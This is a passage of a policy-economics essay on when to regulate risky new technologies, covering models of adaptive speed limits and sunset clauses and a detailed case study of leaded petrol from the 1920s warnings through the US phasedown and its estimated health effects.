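In this model, news about a disaster arrives at the same speed whether everyone uses the technology or nobody does. Gans (2024) calls this kind of learning by waiting "lab learning" in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which harms come to light only through use. If people learn only by doing, they learn nothing during a pause.

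Gans's model has two periods. Suppose full use of a technology brings a benefit of 1 per period, but people think there is a 35% chance that it also does damage of 3. The expected loss is 0.05 per period, so without any chance to learn, they should not use the technology. Now suppose that, if the damage is real, the chance of discovering it in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts the technology.

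If adoption is reversible, everyone should adopt. The expected loss in the first period is 0.05, but people will then know whether the technology is safe, and there is a 65% chance that it is and they can keep using it. If adoption is irreversible, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first, the best choice is to adopt in about 46% of the economy. People then accept some permanent damage if the technology proves harmful, in return for finding out whether it is. So even when mistakes are permanent, the chance to learn can be a reason for a pessimist to start adopting, while it is a reason for an optimist who would otherwise have adopted everywhere at once to hold back.

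Economists had a similar dispute in the 1980s over environmental projects. Fisher and Hanemann agreed that the case for some development is stronger when only development can provide the information. But they thought this was uncommon where the main uncertainty was about environmental harm. Drilling off the California coast reveals whether there is oil, for instance, but biologists can study a threatened plant's medical value without anyone developing the land.

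They also asked how much development it takes to get the information, which matters a great deal for Gans's argument. If a side effect affects one user in 10,000 at random, it has a 95% chance of appearing at least once among 30,000 users. A product with a billion users could reach that number in a small trial. But a trial will miss harms that appear only at scale, as in Gans's best examples. A social media algorithm may seem harmless in a short test and still change how people behave once everyone uses it.

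The four cases are some evidence against the strict version of learning by doing. In each, the first serious warning came before anyone had measured injuries from wide use, although those warnings gave little indication of how large the harm would be.

A second paper, *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024), concludes that making firms liable for harm after it occurs works better than early restrictions in many situations, again assuming that harms surface mainly through adoption. The paper begins with leaded petrol and the CFC refrigerant freon, which are awkward examples for liability because the injuries were so hard to trace.

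### Adaptive speed limits

People probably learn about most technologies in both ways. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both in a model where a firm decides how far to scale up a technology in each period. Scaling up reveals some information, but the rest comes only with time, such as a side effect that takes years to appear however many people use the product. The regulator can use taxes, caps or any mixture of them, but does not know exactly what the firm knows or wants.

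Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. It caps the technology's scale at each date, and the regulator moves the cap as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. The firm may scale up to the cap without paying anything, but no further.

They prove that no other policy has a better worst case than the cap. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, the public can't do better than the regulator's own plan, so no policy can guarantee more than that. The cap guarantees this much because a firm that scales up to it is following the plan, while one that stops short has found some reason for caution. Since the firm is more willing to take risks than the public is, that reason should persuade the public too.

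The proof rests on three assumptions:

- Nobody can reverse the scaling.
- The firm knows at least as much as the regulator.
- The firm gives less weight to harms than the public does, or more weight to gains.

The second is realistic for most new technologies. The third often holds, but not always. A firm that feared lawsuits or bad publicity out of proportion to the real danger might hold back a useful product, and a cap would not correct that. The guarantee also depends on the regulator's plan, because a regulator with badly mistaken beliefs about the risk will set the cap in the wrong place.

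Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, among the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one that a regulator would never later have reason to replace. This is a practical advantage, because a legislature can't bind its successors.

In practice, a regulator would need a measure of scale that firms can't easily game, staff who can interpret new evidence, and penalties large enough that no firm would break the cap. Clinical trials of new drugs come close to this arrangement. A drug company usually tests a drug on dozens of people, then hundreds, then thousands, and needs good results at each stage before it can go on. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. Anyone proposing to pace AI development has to answer these questions.

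They say that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful models have done no significant harm and people have learned a great deal from them. But three years without a disaster is weak evidence about a danger that may take ten years to appear. With the numbers in the Acemoglu–Lensman example, it would lower the estimated probability of a disaster only from 20% to about 16%.

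### Rules that expire or adjust

Legislators already have ways to make a rule adjustable. A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. A review date requires officials to report on the rule by a set date, but the rule stays in force unless someone changes it. A trigger tightens or loosens a rule automatically when a measured quantity crosses a set level.

The sandbox in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is in effect a ban with a sunset clause. Its end date is a guess about when people will know enough. If the evidence comes late, the ban ends too soon, and if early evidence shows the technology is safe, people still go without it longer than necessary. An adaptive speed limit is closer to a trigger because it changes with the evidence. But a trigger needs a reliable measurement, which is often missing in a technology's early years.

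The usual objection is that temporary rules tend to stay. Britain brought back its income tax in 1842 for three years, and Parliament has renewed it ever since. In 1998 the US Congress banned new taxes on internet access for three years, then extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016. Some temporary rules do expire on schedule, as the US ban on certain semi-automatic weapons did in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it. A few examples can't show how often temporary rules outlive their purpose, but the risk is real. Pindyck also doubts that governments could revise a major environmental policy often, given how hard it is to agree on one in the first place.

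Permanent rules are at least as hard to change as rules with expiry dates. The commentary *The negative feedback loop that could "doom" AI* gives the example of the 1970 US environmental review law, which lawmakers made little effort to improve for decades after its drawbacks became obvious. Because that law has no expiry date, its history supports including sunset clauses and is not evidence that they fail.

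A government that adopts a temporary rule should account for the chance that it will outlast its expiry date. Suppose a rule costs 1 unit a year and is due to lapse after five years. If it is certain to lapse on time, its total cost is 5 units. If there is a 40% chance that it lasts 50 years instead, the expected cost is 23 units, more than four times as much.

When a rule expires, firms also don't get back the money they have already spent complying with it. A sunset clause is therefore most useful for a rule with ongoing costs, such as paperwork or lost sales, and much less useful for one that makes firms rebuild their factories. It can weaken a good rule, because a firm that expects a ban to lapse has less reason to develop a substitute.

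### Questions for the four cases

All three views can be right about some technologies, depending on the values that go into these models. History can't supply a figure for μ or η, but it can help to answer five questions about each case:

- Was the harm knowable at the time? This covers what people believed about the danger and how fast they could have learned more. It also matters whether research could have revealed the harm or only wide use could. If research was enough, holding the technology back would have cost less in lost knowledge, which favours an early rule.
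- How much harm did each year of delay add? In Pindyck's example waiting is attractive partly because a single year adds little. Delay is much more dangerous when use of a technology is doubling every few years.
- Could anyone have undone the harm? If the damage fades once people stop using a product, a late rule can recover much of what an early one would have saved. If it is permanent, or if users can't switch back, a late rule can only prevent further harm.
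- Would firms and users have obeyed a rule? The models largely take this for granted, along with a government that is able to pass the rule.
- What did early rules cost, and how much of that cost could a government have recovered by lifting them? High and unrecoverable costs favour waiting, while low or recoverable ones favour starting early and adjusting later.

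## Leaded petrol in the 1920s: whether a ban was possible

In the early 1920s a car turned only about 5% of the energy in its petrol into motion. Engineers knew that compressing the mixture of fuel and air more tightly before ignition would raise that share, but American petrol burned too violently when they did, making a rattle called knock. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley and other researchers at General Motors discovered that tetraethyl lead, a liquid compound of lead, stopped the knock. Three cubic centimetres, about a penny's worth, treated a gallon.

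### Warnings and the first evidence

The first official warning came before the fuel went on sale. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and Gee's chapter in the European Environment Agency's second volume of cases, describes how the chemist William Mansfield Clark alerted the US Public Health Service in 1922. Clark thought lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. Surgeon General Hugh Cumming, who ran the Service, asked the chairman of General Motors whether the company had considered the danger. Midgley replied that it had, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", and that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect. Sales began in Dayton, Ohio, in February 1923.

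Independent evidence was slow to arrive because no independent body funded the research. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who studied exhaust gases, turned down an offer from General Motors because it gave him too little freedom. The Public Health Service had no funds, so the federal Bureau of Mines did the research with money from General Motors. The historian William Kovarik writes in *ETHYL* (2005) that the contract let the company control when the results came out. In October 1924 the Bureau reported that lead was unlikely to build up in the streets. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial poisons, objected that the researchers had ventilated the animals' cages well and had not let the dust accumulate.

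That same week, five men died at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey after hallucinations and fits of violence. Others had already died at plants in Dayton and southern New Jersey. A workers' health group counted 11 deaths by May 1925, and Kovarik later counted at least 19. These men had worked with the concentrated additive, so their deaths provided little evidence about the danger of exhaust fumes. But the deaths turned a private correspondence among scientists into a public controversy.

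### The conference of 20 May 1925

On 5 May 1925 the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had set up to sell the additive, suspended sales. By then motorists had bought about 300 million gallons of leaded petrol. A company representative said the board had acted without pressure, although the Public Health Service later recorded that Cumming had suggested the suspension.

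Two weeks later Cumming brought scientists, health officers, unions and companies together in Washington for a one-day conference. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) is a verbatim record of it. Henderson estimated that a person who spent ten hours in heavy traffic would inhale about half a milligram of lead, and a garage worker might inhale 2.5 milligrams. He cited an earlier estimate that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause lead poisoning in time. Joseph Aub of Harvard calculated that if all American petrol contained the additive, cars would scatter 50,000 tons of lead a year. Hamilton said that nobody could control conditions across a whole country the way a careful employer could in a factory.

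Health officers who had looked for injuries had found none. In Detroit they interviewed 170 men who had handled the fuel or the additive for an average of 11 months. Nine had been ill, and the only one who blamed the petrol took it back under questioning. Emery Hayhurst of the Ohio health department had similar reports from 11 cities, and thought some poisonings should have appeared after two and a quarter years of sales. Needleman and Gee point out that Hayhurst was also a paid consultant to Ethyl. Henderson replied that not one good doctor in a thousand would recognise a mild case. If he was right, the Ohio cities would have reported no injuries even if the fuel was causing some.

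David Edsall, a Harvard dean with long experience of lead poisoning, thought the discussion had clearly established a hazard but not its size, and that measuring it would take a very large, long and careful study. Henderson predicted in 1925 that lead poisoning would "come on so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed (quoted in Needleman and Gee).

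Two of the health experts, Matthias Nicoll and Haven Emerson, moved that sales remain suspended until a committee of specialists had reported. Frank Howard, who represented Ethyl, was inclined to agree that the company shouldn't resume sales yet, but objected "most strenuously" to the conference making that decision. The delegates then unanimously passed a weaker resolution that asked for a committee and praised the company's own decision to suspend sales.

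### What the expert committee could and could not find

The physiologist William Howell chaired the seven-member committee, which first met on 15 June 1925 and signed its report on 17 January 1926. In those seven months, investigators examined 252 garage and filling station attendants, chauffeurs and factory workers. They looked for stippling, a pattern of dots that lead produces in red blood cells, and for discoloured gums and weak muscles. They also tested air and dust. Some of the workers had stippled cells or had stored a little lead, but the investigators found no clear case of lead poisoning among the drivers and garage workers.

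*The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (Howell, Chesley and colleagues, 1926) found "no good grounds" for banning leaded petrol, as long as suitable regulations governed its sale and use. But the study could not have detected slow, low-level poisoning. Leaded petrol had been on sale for less than three years, and the signs the investigators looked for, such as changes in the gums and muscles, appear only at fairly high doses. A child who had lost a few IQ points would not have shown them. The study also covered only people exposed at work, although doctors had been reporting children poisoned by lead paint since the 1890s.

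An even greater difficulty was that most of the exposure had not happened yet. American producers sold about 1 million pounds of tetraethyl lead in 1926, and Americans used about 510 million pounds in 1956, according to the U.S. Public Health Service's *Report Surgeon General's Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead* (1959). Even an excellent 1925 study could not have observed the effects of 500 times as much lead. The committee had to predict how much lead people would breathe, and its main evidence was a test by Ethyl's own laboratory in which about 70% of the lead seemed to stay in the engine. Kovarik argues that the test was misleading because deposits build up only at first, and the engine ran for just 1,000 hours. Independent scientists who measured street air in the 1960s found far more lead than the committee had expected.

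Howell and colleagues acknowledged that they had studied few people for a short time. They wrote that widespread use might create very different conditions and that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". They asked for public money to continue it, but none came, and for about 40 years nearly all research on the subject depended on the industry.

Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, was the most influential of the industry's researchers. At the 1925 conference he reported lead in the urine and stools of men from a city where nobody sold leaded petrol. Edsall thought this meant the measurements were wrong. Kehoe later found lead in Mexican villagers too, and argued that some lead in the body was natural and harmless.

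When Ethyl asked in 1958 to raise the maximum dose, another committee of experts had to advise the Surgeon General without the records that Howell's committee had wanted. In its 1959 report, the new committee called the missing research regrettable, because figures on lead in people's bodies since 1926 would have allowed a more objective decision. It still accepted an increase from 3 to 4 cubic centimetres a gallon, on the grounds that the available data did not show a significant new hazard, so the gap in the evidence favoured the industry for a second time.

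### Substitutes for lead

Midgley knew of alternatives to tetraethyl lead when he told a meeting of chemists in April 1925 that it was the only available material that could prevent engine knock. In 1921 he had driven to an engineers' meeting in a car running on petrol blended with 30% ethanol, and had praised the fuel there. Kovarik and the European Environment Agency both conclude that ethanol was a workable alternative, but their judgements are not independent, because Kovarik wrote that part of the Agency's chapter.

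There is good engineering evidence that ethanol blends were a workable alternative to leaded petrol. In 1933 US military tests found that a blend with 20% ethanol performed almost exactly as well as leaded petrol, and by 1925 about two dozen other countries routinely used such blends. Ethanol and petrol can separate if water gets into the tank, but small amounts of other additives largely prevented this.

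The cost of ethanol blends is much less certain. Midgley thought ethanol from farm waste would cost $2 a gallon, while the Ford Motor Company told a member of Howell's committee that producers could make it for 10 to 20 cents. At 15% to 20% ethanol, a gallon of blend would have contained 1.5 to 4 cents' worth of ethanol at Ford's prices and 30 to 40 cents' worth at Midgley's, compared with a penny's worth of lead in a gallon of leaded petrol. The true extra cost was lower because the ethanol also replaced some petrol. Kovarik's earlier paper, *ETHYL* (2003), quotes the British fuel researcher Eugene Ormandy, who saw no technical problem with ethanol blends but thought that alcohol couldn't compete with petrol at the prices of the time. When an American company did sell a blend in the 1930s, it cost dealers about a penny a gallon more than leaded petrol, and the company's plant had closed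 by 1939. Kovarik partly blames unfair competition from Ethyl.

The supply of ethanol would have become a problem only gradually. The average gallon of petrol sold in 1926 contained about a hundredth of the full dose of lead, so in effect only about 1% of petrol was leaded. Replacing the lead in that petrol would have taken no more than about 30 million gallons of ethanol. The head of Ethyl expected Americans to use 15 billion gallons of petrol that year. Blending ethanol into all of it would have taken at least 2.25 billion gallons of ethanol, 25 times what American distillers had made for lamps around 1860.

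Benzene, then usually called benzol, was already a commercial success. Howard told the conference that 70% of the petrol sold in Baltimore in 1923 was a benzene blend, usually containing 40% to 50% benzene. He also said that benzene was a cumulative poison that caused a dangerous anaemia, and that Massachusetts had passed a law against using it in factories. Scientists later found that it causes cancer. If refiners across the country had responded to a lead ban by using benzene, the ban could have replaced one serious poison with another.

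General Motors had tried other additives. Iodine and aniline, a chemical used in dyes, both stopped knock, but either had to make up 2% or 3% of the fuel, and manufacturers couldn't get enough. A better option was petrol that knocked less without an additive. Some crude oils yielded it, and new refining methods were beginning to produce it from others. By the mid-1930s Sunoco was the only major American brand without lead, which suggests that a large refiner could compete without it.

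In 1925 motorists could also have kept using ordinary petrol. Nearly all cars had engines designed for it, and Americans kept driving for about a year while Ethyl's sales were suspended. Charles Kettering, the company's president, expected engines with higher compression to go at least 50% further on a gallon. The largest drawback of a ban was probably that it would have delayed some of that gain. The case for the additive was stronger for military aircraft, since a naval officer called it their only satisfactory fuel, but Nicoll and Emerson wanted to stop only sales to the public.

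### Who could have banned it

Cumming opened the conference by explaining that no federal law gave the Public Health Service power over substances like tetraethyl lead, even if they proved harmful. The Service could only investigate and advise. Henderson said that if petrol were a food, the government would already have full authority over it, and he asked for a law to provide that authority. In 1959 the Service still had no legal power over the amount of lead in petrol.

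States and cities could ban leaded petrol, and a few did. Nicoll, New York State's health commissioner, told the conference that New York City had banned it in every form, while the state had banned only the concentrated additive and allowed the diluted fuel under restrictions. A motorist who filled up in Buffalo could break the law by driving into New York City. Needleman and Gee, however, write that the state banned leaded petrol. Kovarik also lists bans in Philadelphia and New Jersey, although according to a chronology in The Nation, Standard Oil itself suspended sales in New Jersey.

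It is uncertain when these bans ended, but they didn't stop leaded petrol from spreading. By the mid-1930s at least 70% of American petrol contained lead. People had forgotten the bans by 1984, when the New York Times called Chicago's prohibition of leaded petrol the first law of its kind.

In May 1926, state health officers approved a model set of the regulations that Howell's committee wanted. Ethyl's president promised to follow it voluntarily, but no state adopted it. The recommended limit of 3 cubic centimetres a gallon came from the industry's existing practice, not from health research. Sales resumed soon afterwards.

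### The Swiss case

Switzerland is often said to have banned leaded petrol from 1925 to 1947. The later date is right, at least for cars. Preis's Swiss study of lead in the air, *Untersuchungen über die Bleigehalte der Luft, verursacht durch bleihaltiges Autobenzin*, records that the authorities allowed the fuel in 1947 and set up a commission of experts to monitor its effects.

The 1925 starting date for the Swiss ban is unconfirmed. A letter from the Ethyl Export Corporation (1931) to Kehoe shows that the company was still seeking permission to sell in Switzerland. The Swiss authorities had asked a Professor Zangger for an opinion, which was very unfavourable. After the company complained, they asked Max Cloetta, a professor in Zurich, for another. The letter shows that the fuel was not yet permitted in 1931, but it does not show that a ban had begun in 1925.

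Cloetta's report, enclosed with the letter, also advised against the fuel. He wrote that the existing tests on people proved nothing because symptoms could take years to appear, and that a reliable answer would take about ten years. He added that if Swiss drivers really needed petrol that didn't knock, refiners could add 10% to 15% alcohol, which would also use up a national surplus. The company's representative dismissed this as a private opinion about economics.

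It is not clear why the Swiss government changed its mind in 1947. Still, the episode shows that a government with power over new fuels could refuse leaded petrol while the evidence was incomplete. The Netherlands and Denmark, which had just given Ethyl permission, evidently had similar powers. Refusing was easier for Switzerland than it would have been for the United States, because Switzerland had a surplus of alcohol and no companies like General Motors or Standard Oil.

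### The five links in 1925

Several leading experts had good reason to expect slow poisoning on a large scale, though nobody foresaw the effect on children's intelligence. This strongly supports the first part of the claim, that enough was known about the danger. A ban would also have been easy to enforce at first, because Ethyl controlled the supply and its board had stopped sales nationwide with one decision.

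Substitutes for lead were good enough for the first few years, and probably would have remained so if refining had still improved as it did. A ban also looks very likely to have had a net benefit, given the damage from lead that later studies found, though heavy use of benzene would have reduced that benefit.

Politics was by far the biggest obstacle to a ban. A national ban needed a new law from Congress or separate action by dozens of states. Health officers were undecided, and the companies had promised to conserve oil, which many people believed would soon run out. But a ban was still possible. Nicoll expected most health officials to accept Cumming's opinion, and the company had said it would stop selling the fuel if it proved dangerous. A committee that required evidence of safety, as Edsall and Cloetta did, could have recommended a longer suspension based on the same data, and more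 states might then have followed New York City.

Our rough estimates are 95% each for knowledge and obedience, 85% for a substitute, 90% for a net benefit and 30% for politics. If we treat the five links as independent, which is a simplification, the chance that all of them held is about 21%. If Cumming had had the power and the will to ban the fuel, the chance would have been about 69%, because only the other four links would have been in doubt.

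A permanent ban could also have come in 1930 instead of 1925 and still have kept nearly all the lead out of the air. From 1924 to 1930, American producers sold about 30 million pounds of tetraethyl lead, only 6% of what the country used in 1956 alone. By 1930, however, sales were growing fast and nobody outside the industry was looking for harm. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered a competitor to stop telling customers that leaded petrol was dangerous.

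## How much harm the later lead rules prevented

The United States began to remove lead from petrol in the 1970s, partly to protect children and partly because lead ruins catalytic converters. Carmakers used the converters to meet the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970, which required much cleaner exhausts. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) describes the rules that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued in 1974. From the 1975 model year, new cars with converters had to run on unleaded petrol. Petrol stations had to sell it, and the new cars had filler openings that accepted only unleaded nozzles.

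### The limits on refiners

The EPA also planned limits on the lead that refiners could use, but postponed them from 1975 to October 1979. Large refiners then had to average no more than 0.8 grams of lead per gallon across all their petrol, and 0.5 grams a year later. Unleaded petrol counted towards the average, so a refiner could comply by selling more of it without reducing the lead in its leaded petrol. The Reagan administration considered relaxing the limits, but decided against it in 1982 after new health evidence and strong protests. A new limit applied only to leaded petrol. It started at 1.1 grams per gallon and fell to 0.5 in 1985 and 0.1 in 1986. A full ban followed in 1996, when almost no leaded petrol was left.

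Newell and Rogers cite an estimate that the limits on refiners accounted for about 36% of the fall in petrol lead between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons. Most of the rest came from drivers replacing old cars with ones that needed unleaded petrol. So a rule aimed mainly at other pollutants accounted for the larger part of the reduction.

Small refineries found the limits hardest to meet because they lacked the equipment to make knock-resistant petrol without lead. From late 1982 the EPA let refineries that used less lead than the limit sell the difference as credits to those that used more, and from 1985 refineries could also save credits for later. By the spring of 1987, traded credits covered more than half of all the lead in use. The system saved refiners hundreds of millions of dollars. *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption* (Kerr and Newell, 2003), which followed American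 refineries from 1971 to 1995, found that tighter limits led more of them to install new equipment. Under trading, refineries that could install it cheaply were more likely to do so, while the others bought credits. According to *Leading the Charge*, a history of the programme, trading also helped build political consensus for strict limits that small refineries would otherwise have fought.

Petrol stations found a loophole in the scheme. They could add alcohol to leaded petrol, which lowered its lead content per gallon, and sell the resulting credits. About 600 of these blenders were reporting trades by early 1986, and their error-filled reports overwhelmed the EPA's computer system.

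The EPA expected the final limit to cost $608 million in 1986. It expected benefits that year of about $1.9 billion from healthier children, cleaner air and lower running costs for cars, and more than $5 billion from lower blood pressure in adults. The limit was therefore worth adopting even without the blood pressure benefits.

### How blood lead followed petrol lead

American health authorities now follow up any child with more than 3.5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (μg/dL). In the late 1970s, nearly 80% of American children aged one to five had at least 10 μg/dL, and by the early 1990s fewer than 5% did, according to *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (Angrand, Collins and colleagues, 2022). Average blood lead in the whole population fell by more than 90% between 1976 and 1995.

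The United States also restricted lead in house paint and plumbing in those years, so the American figures can't show how much of the fall was due to petrol. Comparisons between countries help, because governments removed lead from petrol at different times. An earlier review of 17 studies from five continents found that blood lead fell as petrol lead fell, with a typical correlation of 0.94. In most places that removed all the lead from petrol, average blood lead settled at about 3 μg/dL. Christchurch, New Zealand, was one exception. Blood lead there fell substantially between 1978 and 1984 while petrol lead did not change, so either other sources had shrunk or laboratories had improved their methods.

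### The estimate of 824 million IQ points

*Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) gives the most widely quoted estimate of the total IQ loss from lead. By 2015, lead had lowered the IQs of Americans then alive by an estimated 824 million points in total, or 2.6 points per person on average. More than 170 million of them had blood lead above 5 μg/dL as young children. People born between 1966 and 1970 lost the most, an average of 5.9 points.

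McFarland and colleagues estimated IQ loss from blood lead using *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* (Lanphear and colleagues, 2005), which combined seven studies that followed 1,333 children from infancy. There, a rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 μg/dL was associated with a loss of 3.9 IQ points, and a further rise to 20 μg/dL with a loss of only 1.9 more. The first few micrograms therefore appear to do the most damage.

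The weakest part of the estimate is the blood lead levels before 1976, because no national survey measured them. McFarland and colleagues used blood and petrol figures from 1976 to 1993 to fit curves relating the share of children at each level of blood lead to the amount of leaded petrol Americans used. They then applied those curves to the petrol figures for 1940 to 1975 to estimate blood lead in those years.

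The curves fit well, but curves nearly always fit well when two quantities both fall steadily for 17 years. There was no survey between 1980 and 1988, so McFarland and colleagues filled the gap with a straight line. Lead from paint, pipes and the solder in food cans was falling over the same period, and the curves may include some of that decline in petrol's effect. If so, they will predict too much lead from petrol for children of the 1940s and 1950s, and too little from other sources. McFarland and colleagues acknowledge that they had to assume the relationship was the same in both periods.

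Some early measurements provide a partial check on the reconstruction. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* (Chen, Gazze and colleagues, 2025) reports that American screening programmes between 1972 and 1975 found 11% of children had blood lead levels above 40 μg/dL. The reconstruction puts only about 7% of children born from 1966 to 1975 above 30 μg/dL. Screening programmes tend to test where poisoning is likely, so their figures should be higher, but they give no sign that the reconstruction is too high for the early 1970s. No comparable measurements exist for the 1940s.

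These figures also allow a rough estimate of the harm the phase-out prevented. If people born between 1981 and 2015 had been exposed to as much lead as those born between 1966 and 1975, they would have lost about 860 million IQ points, rather than about 150 million. The difference, about 700 million, is an upper limit on the benefit of the petrol rules, because it includes the benefit of removing lead from paint, pipes and cans, and assumes that leaded petrol use would otherwise have stayed at its peak for 40 years.

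McFarland, Reuben and Hauer also applied their method to mental health. *Contribution of childhood lead exposure to psychopathology in the US population* (2025) estimates that lead caused 151 million additional mental disorders among Americans by 2015. This total is much less certain than the IQ total, which has its own problems. The researchers state that it assumes the published links between lead and mental illness are causal, and those links come from fairly small studies. *Association of Childhood Lead Exposure With Adult Personality Traits* (2019) covered 579 people in New Zealand who had been tested for lead at age 11. Each additional 5 μg/dL was associated with a score about 1.5 points higher on a measure of adult mental illness scaled like IQ, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 2.8. *Blood Lead Concentrations and Depressive and Anxiety Symptoms in Childhood* (January 2026), a study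 of 218 American children, linked lead to depression but not to anxiety.

### Deaths near race tracks

All these totals depend on correlations. Poor children are more likely to live near busy roads and in old houses with flaking paint, and poverty also affects test scores and health. A natural experiment can separate the effects of lead from those of poverty.

American stock-car racing was exempt from the ban on leaded petrol, but NASCAR, its main organiser, and a smaller organiser switched to unleaded fuel in 2007. Hollingsworth and Rudik (2019), in *The social cost of leaded gasoline*, compared counties that held races with counties farther away, before and after the switch. While the cars still used leaded fuel, lead in the air rose after each race, and the share of tested children with high blood lead was 17% greater in race counties. After the switch, deaths among people aged 65 and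 over fell by 1.7% in race counties and by 0.8% in neighbouring counties, relative to counties farther away. Deaths from diabetes, which should not depend on racing fuel, showed no such change.

Hollingsworth and Rudik calculate that races using leaded fuel caused 32,000 early deaths between 1999 and 2006, and that each gram of lead did at least $1,100 of damage. The published version, *The Effect of Leaded Gasoline on Elderly Mortality* (2021), gives the same damage per gram. The races emitted about 2 million grams of lead a year, or about one early death for every 500 grams. That rate can't be extrapolated to the half a million tons of lead that the limits on refiners removed, because it would imply about 900 million deaths, several times the population of the United States.

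So the figure can't apply to the 1970s. This may be because additional lead does less harm when the air already contains a lot of it, and Hollingsworth and Rudik warn that their result holds only for the cleaner air of recent decades. The estimate may also be too high. The switch came just before the 2008 recession, which could have affected race counties differently, although the gap in death rates did not close when the economy recovered. The study is good evidence that lead in petrol kills adults, but it can't be used to estimate how many it killed before the phase-out.

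### Swedish children and American test scores

Sweden cut the maximum lead content of petrol by 80% between 1973 and 1981. The cut reduced exposure more in places with heavy traffic. *Understanding How Low Levels of Early Lead Exposure Affect Children's Life Trajectories* (Grönqvist, Nilsson and Robling, 2020) used this difference to study 800,000 children. It used the lead in moss to measure exposure, because moss has no roots and takes up lead only from the air, and compared children born in the same neighbourhood in different years.

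Children exposed to less lead did better as they grew up, especially boys. In an earlier version of the study, *Early lead exposure and outcomes in adulthood* (2017), a fall in boys' blood lead from 10 to 5 μg/dL raised their chance of finishing secondary school by 10% and lowered their chance of a conviction for property crime by about 3 percentage points. Below a level between 3 and 5 μg/dL, further reductions made much less difference. The researchers estimated these blood levels from moss samples for each neighbourhood because they did not have a blood test for every child.

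Two of the Swedish results fit poorly with the IQ total. Lead affected traits such as persistence and emotional stability, but Grönqvist and colleagues found no consistent effect on young men's cognitive test scores. The effect of lead also flattened at low levels, whereas McFarland and colleagues relied on a pattern in which the first micrograms do the most harm. But Swedish children had less lead in their blood than American children even before the phase-out, so the study can't rule out a large effect on intelligence at American levels.

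Studies do find that lead lowers test scores. Aizer, Currie, Simon and Vivier (2018) studied children in Rhode Island, where the state made landlords reduce lead hazards in rented homes. A fall of 1 μg/dL in a child's blood lead reduced the chance of being far below the expected standard in reading by about 1 percentage point, from an average of 12%. Most of that lead came from old paint, so a Florida study is a closer test for petrol. It found that exposure to lead from NASCAR races had lowered the share of pupils who reached the state standard by 4.4 percentage points, The Hill reported. *Heavy metal exposure in early life*, a thesis from Lund University, found that petrol lead had a strong negative effect on mathematics and English scores in Uganda. However, test scores also reflect persistence and self-control, as Grönqvist and colleagues point out, so lower scores do not necessarily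 mean lower intelligence.

### The dispute over crime

Violent crime in the United States fell sharply in the 1990s, about 20 years after lead in petrol began to decline. The economist Jessica Wolpaw Reyes compared states where lead in petrol fell at different rates and concluded in 2007 that the phase-out accounted for as much as 56% of the decline in violent crime.

Higney, Hanley and Moro (2022), in *The Lead-Crime Hypothesis*, collected 542 estimates of the link between lead and crime from 24 studies. They found clear signs of publication bias: researchers and journals had published results showing a link more readily than results showing none. They corrected for this in more than a million ways. Their main estimate is that a 10% fall in lead reduces crime by about 0.9%. Higney (2023) reports that, on that basis, the fall in lead may explain 7% to 28% of the fall in American homicides.

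That range depends partly on which studies are considered good. An earlier draft of the meta-analysis, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Does reducing lead exposure limit crime?* (2022), gave a range of 0% to 36%, with an effect close to zero in the highest-quality studies. Swedish data suggest a modest effect. In *Childhood Lead Exposure and Criminal Behavior* (2014), an early version of their work, Grönqvist and colleagues estimated that the phase-out cut crime by 7% to 14%. Lead probably contributed to the crime wave, but it now looks unlikely to have been the main cause. The meta-analysis doesn't directly refute Reyes, because figures for homicide and for all violent crime are not strictly comparable.

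### What an earlier ban would have saved

The IQ and mental health estimates both cover each generation, but the IQ estimate is less uncertain, so it is the better basis for calculating how much harm a ban in the 1920s would have prevented. McFarland and colleagues give average IQ losses for people born from 1961 to 1975, which imply a total loss of 346 million points. For other birth years, they report only how many people in each group had blood lead levels above 5 μg/dL. The table below divides the remaining 478 million points in proportion to those numbers, at about 4.4 points for each person above that level. This probably overstates the loss in the 1940s, when most children were only lightly exposed.

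| Born | Alive in 2015 (millions) | IQ points lost (millions) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1960 | 69 | 238 | 29% |
| 1961–1975 | 64 | 346 | 42% |
| 1976–1985 | 42 | 158 | 19% |
| 1986–2015 | 127 | 82 | 10% |

About 71% of the loss fell on people born before 1976, whose blood lead levels were all predicted rather than measured. Another 19% fell on children born during the phase-out. A ban in the 1920s would have protected both groups, so it could have saved at most about 740 million points. The true saving would have been smaller for four reasons.

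Without leaded petrol, children would still have taken in lead from paint, pipes and food cans. People born from 1940 to 1985 lost an average of 4.3 IQ points, which corresponds to a blood lead level of about 12 μg/dL in the combined study of seven cohorts. If the other sources alone would have left them at 5 μg/dL, they would still have lost 1.3 points, and petrol caused the remaining 69% of the loss. If the other sources would have left them at 8 μg/dL, petrol's share falls to 33%. The share falls this steeply because the first micrograms do the most damage, and children would have taken those in anyway.

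Some people would have broken the ban, though probably few, because one company controlled the supply in 1925. Drivers and refiners did evade the later rules, for example by putting cheaper leaded petrol into cars built for unleaded.

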